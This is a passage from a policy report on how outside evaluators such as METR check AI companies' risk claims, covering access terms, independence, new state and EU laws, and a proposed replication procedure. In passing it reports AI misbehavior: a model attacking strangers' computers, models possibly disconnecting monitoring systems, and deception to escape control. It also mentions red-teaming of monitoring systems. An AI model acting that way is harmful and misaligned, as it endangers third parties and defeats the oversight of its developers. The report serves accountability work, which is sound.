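METR had a list of disagreements within three weeks. Drafting, exchanging comments and Anthropic's publication review took the other six weeks, although the dates don't show how many hours anyone worked.

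Because METR started late, nobody outside Anthropic had judged the company's evidence when it decided to release the model. If Anthropic had shared the same evidence three weeks before launch, it could have read METR's objections before deciding what to claim. But METR relied partly on evidence from after the release, which gave it a better basis for judging the model. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and might have classed some of its objections as critical or reached a different verdict.

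METR took longer to report on the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026. Anthropic's risk report on them was out by mid-August, when SiliconANGLE covered it. METR published its review of the misalignment argument on October 20, 97 days after the date the claims covered, and its review of the research-automation argument on November 5, 113 days after that date. On September 22, before either review, METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Customers were therefore using newer models by the time they could read an outside opinion on the July models.

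A review before release comes too late for some risks. Anthropic's employees were using the unreleased Model 2 in July, and several of the dangers in the company's risk report arise from internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before then. The deadline for replicating claims about internal risks should be the start of wide use inside the company.

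### What can outsiders check before a launch?

Some checks take an afternoon and others take months. The table combines recorded durations with estimates.

| Check | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recount a survey of 16 employees from the original answers | A few hours | Estimate |
| Rerun a fixed benchmark on the release checkpoint | A few days | Estimate |
| Attack a company's monitoring system to find weaknesses | Three weeks, with one or two people | Two METR exercises in 2026 |
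| Run a long agent task 3,000 times, 100 at a time | 12 days to six weeks | Runs of 10 to 34 hours |
| Review a written argument about risk | 19 days to a list of objections, nine weeks to publication | METR's review of the Opus 4.6 claim |
| Measure how fast a company's research is speeding up | Eleven weeks, with about two and a half full-time people | METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic |

The last row comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which adds that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. That is about 28 person-weeks of work, and no company will delay the release of a finished model for it.

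The slow checks can start before the model is finished, however. Most of an argument about risk concerns things that change slowly, such as how the company monitors its agents and who can access the model's weights. An evaluator can review those parts on a fixed schedule and, before each launch, check only whether the new model still fits the argument's assumptions. METR tried something close to this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies' use of AI agents over one month, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each product release.

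The faster checks require access to the right checkpoint. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the model's unedited chain of thought, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Such pre-release access is therefore practical. But METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish the results.

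### Who gets access, and who can stop publication?

The arrangements so far differ in what the evaluator can see and what the company can do about an unwelcome finding.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, March to October 2026 | Internal reports, and in some cases answers to questions and further private material | Veto and redaction in at least two of the reviews |
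| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | The best internal models, their chains of thought and private company information | No approval of the final report, but redaction and a right to leave silently |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |
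| Government institutes | Models that developers choose to share, sometimes before release | Depends on the agreement |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other, 2025 | The other company's released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Each published its own findings |
| Unaffiliated researchers | The public product or downloadable weights | None, but the company can close their accounts |

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing two reviews, one of the research-automation argument in the spring and one on misalignment in October. It didn't block or redact either one. Throughout the spring review, it also let METR say publicly that the review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

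The four-company pilot lacked that protection. Any participant could have left without explanation before approving the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined, seen its results and left. If the worst performers had left that way, METR couldn't have given the public a fair picture of the industry. The right to leave silently can do as much damage as a veto, even though METR did not need the companies' approval for the final text.

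Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for evaluators on October 15. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

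How much these terms improve on the old ones depends on what Anthropic redacts. Its heavy redactions to METR's November assessment showed that an evaluator can be free to publish a conclusion but still have to leave out the reasons for it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. With four assessors, one can notice what another misses. The weak point is the agreed scope, because a developer that expects trouble in one area can leave that area out and still receive accurate reports. The right to request a delay also needs a limit, since a finding that arrives six weeks after launch doesn't much help a customer choosing a model on launch day.

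Government institutes have a clear advantage in that the companies don't fund them. They can also handle classified information about weapons, so they seem the best choice for checking claims about biological or cyber risks. But the UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased models only if developers let it. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, but eWeek reported that Anthropic kept another Claude model out of UK pre-release testing.

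In their exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic found faults in each other's models. Few outsiders know as much about testing large models as a rival developer's staff. But each company had a commercial reason to make the other look bad, and a reason to hold back in case the other retaliated. They also tested models that were already on sale. Such exchanges are a good way to find blind spots, but a rival shouldn't decide whether a claim is true.

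Unaffiliated researchers can publish without any company's permission, and they produced several of the findings in this report, including the ones on Whisper and legal research tools. They usually can't test a model before release. Looking for dangerous behavior may also break the product's terms of use, for example if they try to get around its safeguards, and the company can suspend them or threaten to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or close the accounts of people doing it. An honest company would give up very little by making this promise. It would need conditions, such as leaving other users' data alone and reporting serious flaws privately first.

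### Is METR independent enough?

METR did most of the outside work on Anthropic's risk claims, so its independence matters more than an ordinary reviewer's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give continuing access to embedded evaluators such as METR, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

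Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Auditing rules exclude people with close ties because outsiders usually can't tell whether a friendship affected a judgement. That reason applies here too, even though METR's disclosure doesn't show that any reviewer went easy on a friend.

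The objection about money is weaker. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free tokens, and Gyges points out that tokens are what the companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND program funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could probably afford to lose a $10 million grant, but the access would be harder to replace.

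METR's own account of the four-company pilot is the best evidence for Gyges's case. METR stands by its conclusions, but wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected what it did. It offered companies the right to leave silently, was slow to push back on redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR lists this among the effects of needing to get on with the companies, though it could also be ordinary editorial caution.

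METR's published findings are evidence against a strong bias toward Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted an employee's survey answer, called the company's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and wrote that Anthropic's models may already have crossed a threshold that the company said they had not. It reached the first two findings while Anthropic could veto publication. METR could still have a milder bias, such as giving a friendly company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear. Its overall verdicts on risk, which leave the most room for judgement, have all agreed with Anthropic's, at least as METR's best guess.

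Whether METR has enough staff depends on the job. Gyges puts its size at about 35 people. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in its search for hacking incidents. Six people who each read 100 transcripts a day for 250 days would read 150,000, or 0.03% of them. They could not watch everything the company does, but they could check whether its search methods work and estimate how often a common problem occurs, since a random sample of a few hundred transcripts is enough for such an estimate.

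Gyges is right that METR has no legal authority, and on this point the comparison with banks fails. The US agency that supervises national banks gets most of its money from fees those banks pay, so industry funding does not by itself make a supervisor useless. But a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't stop paying because it disliked an inspection, or ask the examiners to leave. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that can work only while the company lets it in is arguably operationally dependent on that company, however honest its staff are.

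METR can therefore provide a useful outside opinion, but it isn't a regulator and shouldn't be the only outside check. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which removed the veto but did not change who can end the arrangement. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the wider field's independence and science, so replacing METR with another evaluator would not necessarily solve the problem.

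### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that communications about the dismissals may have discouraged open disagreement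 about safety inside the company.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can pass on something confidential while raising a legitimate concern. Outsiders haven't seen the investigation or the messages and don't know how the researchers understood the policies, so OpenAI's account deserves no more automatic trust than a benchmark score it reports.

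Evaluators could be harmed in either case. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic for details about how training had put pressure on its model's written reasoning, and Anthropic found that its earlier answer had been wrong. Such exchanges depend on employees who are willing to check again and report an embarrassing answer. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may send the question to the legal department instead.

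Access agreements could prevent much of this. Each should specify which subjects employees may discuss with the evaluator and through which channels, and bar the company from punishing honest answers within those limits. Clear limits would also help a company with a real leak, because it could point to the rule the employee broke. A few weeks after the firings, OpenAI included METR among its four assessors, so OpenAI now has a chance to write such rules.

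### What do the new laws add?

Contracts with evaluators are voluntary, and companies can end them. Several new laws impose duties that companies can't drop, although most require them to publish information, not to have their claims replicated.

**California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has stricter rules for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million:

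- Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.
- All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large ones must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
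- No covered developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.

The rule on false statements is the most relevant to this report, but it has two important limits. "Catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The rule also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly believes its claim may be safe even with weak evidence, depending on how weak it is. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of Anthropic's or OpenAI's size.

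SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who took a concern about catastrophic risk to METR alone would have no protection under this provision, though other employment laws might help.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reports would help investigators, but the reporting requirement applies only after something has gone wrong.

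Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) gives 2028 as the starting date for the audits. A company that disliked the auditor's questions could not cancel the audit, which answers part of Gyges's objection. But Anthropic released several models in 2026, so an annual audit would come too late for most launches. It is better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures.

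The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to requiring replication before release. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the most capable models for serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator early enough and can't find one. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid outside tests would probably try to use them. Signatories also agree to give outside researchers free access to models after release and not to retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly, which is close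 to the protection Longpre and colleagues proposed. The EU's AI Office gets the full report on each model, but the public may see only a summary.

### Would these laws have reached the disputed claims?

They would have missed most of them. The table treats each law as if it had been in force at the time.

| Disputed claim or omission | Likely reach of the frontier AI laws |
|---|---|
| Scores for o3, Maverick and Astra | None, since the scores were not claims about catastrophic risk |
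| Whisper's accuracy, "hallucination-free" legal research | None |
| GPT-5's answers to people in distress | Little or none |
| Grok 4's missing safety results | SB 53 would have required a report at release |
| The survey of 16 employees on Opus 4.6 | SB 53's rule on false statements covers the subject, but a violation seems unlikely |
| Anthropic's July 2026 explanation of its hacking incidents | Doubtful under SB 53 |
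| Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk as low | SB 53 covers publication, Illinois audits might test the procedures, and the EU code calls for outside evaluation |

Consumer protection law reaches further for ordinary claims about accuracy, as the Workado and Pieces Technologies cases showed, but both cases came after the products were on sale.

Grok 4 is the clearest example of the gap that the new laws would close. xAI released the model about six months before SB 53 took effect. The law would have required xAI to publish a report. The company could still have run poor tests, but outsiders would have had a report to criticize.

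The miscounted survey answer shows why the rule on false statements may rarely apply. Anthropic's summary of the survey concerned catastrophic risk and was inaccurate. But the error changed one answer in 16, METR agreed with the overall conclusion, and Anthropic explained its reasoning when METR asked. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that the error was material and unreasonable.

The hacking incidents don't clearly meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition mostly requires death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mythos 5 attacked strangers' computers, but Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to get around the company's controls, so the company might not have had to report the incident. After a Reuters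 report, members of Congress asked whether OpenAI's models had disconnected monitoring systems. If they had, that incident would be more likely to meet the definition.

State laws could also lose much of their force. Mowshowitz describes a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He also points out that the company supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than California passed.

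### A replication rule that could work

A useful rule has to be quick enough for companies to follow, prevent them from choosing their own examiner, and apply to claims that someone can test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or disprove. That is a good reason to start with narrower claims and ask for the evidence behind the broad ones.

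| Claim | Who should check it | Which version | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The benchmark's operator, or another group with unseen questions | Release checkpoint, in the standard harness and the developer's | In the last week or two before launch |
| Failure rate or honesty | A research group that writes new tasks | Release checkpoint, as customers will use it | Before launch if possible, otherwise within a month |
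| Lack of a dangerous capability | A government institute for weapons and hacking, a specialist group for autonomous work | Near-final checkpoint with safeguards removed, then a short retest of the release version | Before launch or wide internal use |
| Low overall risk | An embedded evaluator, with a second group reviewing its reasoning | All the company's current models, including unreleased ones | Every six months, with a short check before each launch |

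Only claims the company wants to publish would need replication before release. A developer with 40 scores could submit the five in its headline, plus any it uses to argue that the model is safe, and label the rest as its own unchecked results.

The procedure for each claim could run as follows:

1. The developer sends the evaluator the claim, the test plan and the hash of the checkpoint. A public register records that a check has begun.
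2. The developer and evaluator agree on how large a gap between their results would count as a disagreement.
3. The evaluator runs the developer's test, then its own version with new questions.
4. The developer has five working days to point out errors and request redactions. It can't veto the result.
5. Both results appear together in the system card, with the checkpoint, harness and number of attempts beside each.
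6. If the results disagree, each side publishes its explanation, and the claim carries the label "disputed" until a further test settles it.

If a company withdrew from a check halfway through without announcing it, the public register would show that the check had begun and never finished. Readers wouldn't know the reason, but they could ask for it.

The margin in the second step prevents arguments over noise. On a test of 290 questions where a model scores about 25%, two runs could differ by about seven points by chance, so a smaller gap would not count. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 on FrontierMath were 15 points apart. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have announced 25% in December 2024, but it would have had to label the score as an unchecked result from an unreleased model. When o3 launched the following April, customers would have seen Epoch's 10%, along with the differences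 in compute and test problems that might explain the gap.

For the Opus 4.6 survey, the evaluator would have received the 16 original answers before Anthropic published its summary, and would have found the missing answer on the first day by counting them. Persuading Anthropic that a "below 50%" option was too coarse would have taken longer, but the company could have dropped the words "very low" and released the model anyway. A failed or unfinished check would limit what the developer may claim. Whether it should also stop the release depends on how dangerous the model might be.

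Companies will object that more access means more leaks, and the risk is real. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A benchmark operator only needs to send questions and receive answers, so the strictest security can be reserved for the few people who see transcripts, training details or models without safeguards.

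The work would need about twelve full-time people, plus managers, engineers and computing power. If five developers each release six models a year, and checking each release takes three people three weeks, that is 270 person-weeks a year. Two deeper reviews a year for each developer, at METR's 28 person-weeks each, would add 280. Even if this estimate is five times too low, the cost would be tiny compared with what the companies spend on training.

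Finding evaluators that developers can't dismiss will be harder. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign an evaluator to each claim, publish the evaluator's personal and financial ties, and rotate assignments every year or two. No evaluator would lose income or access for reporting a bad result. Developers could set this up by contract now, but any of them could leave after an unfavorable result, so the law would eventually have to require them to take part.
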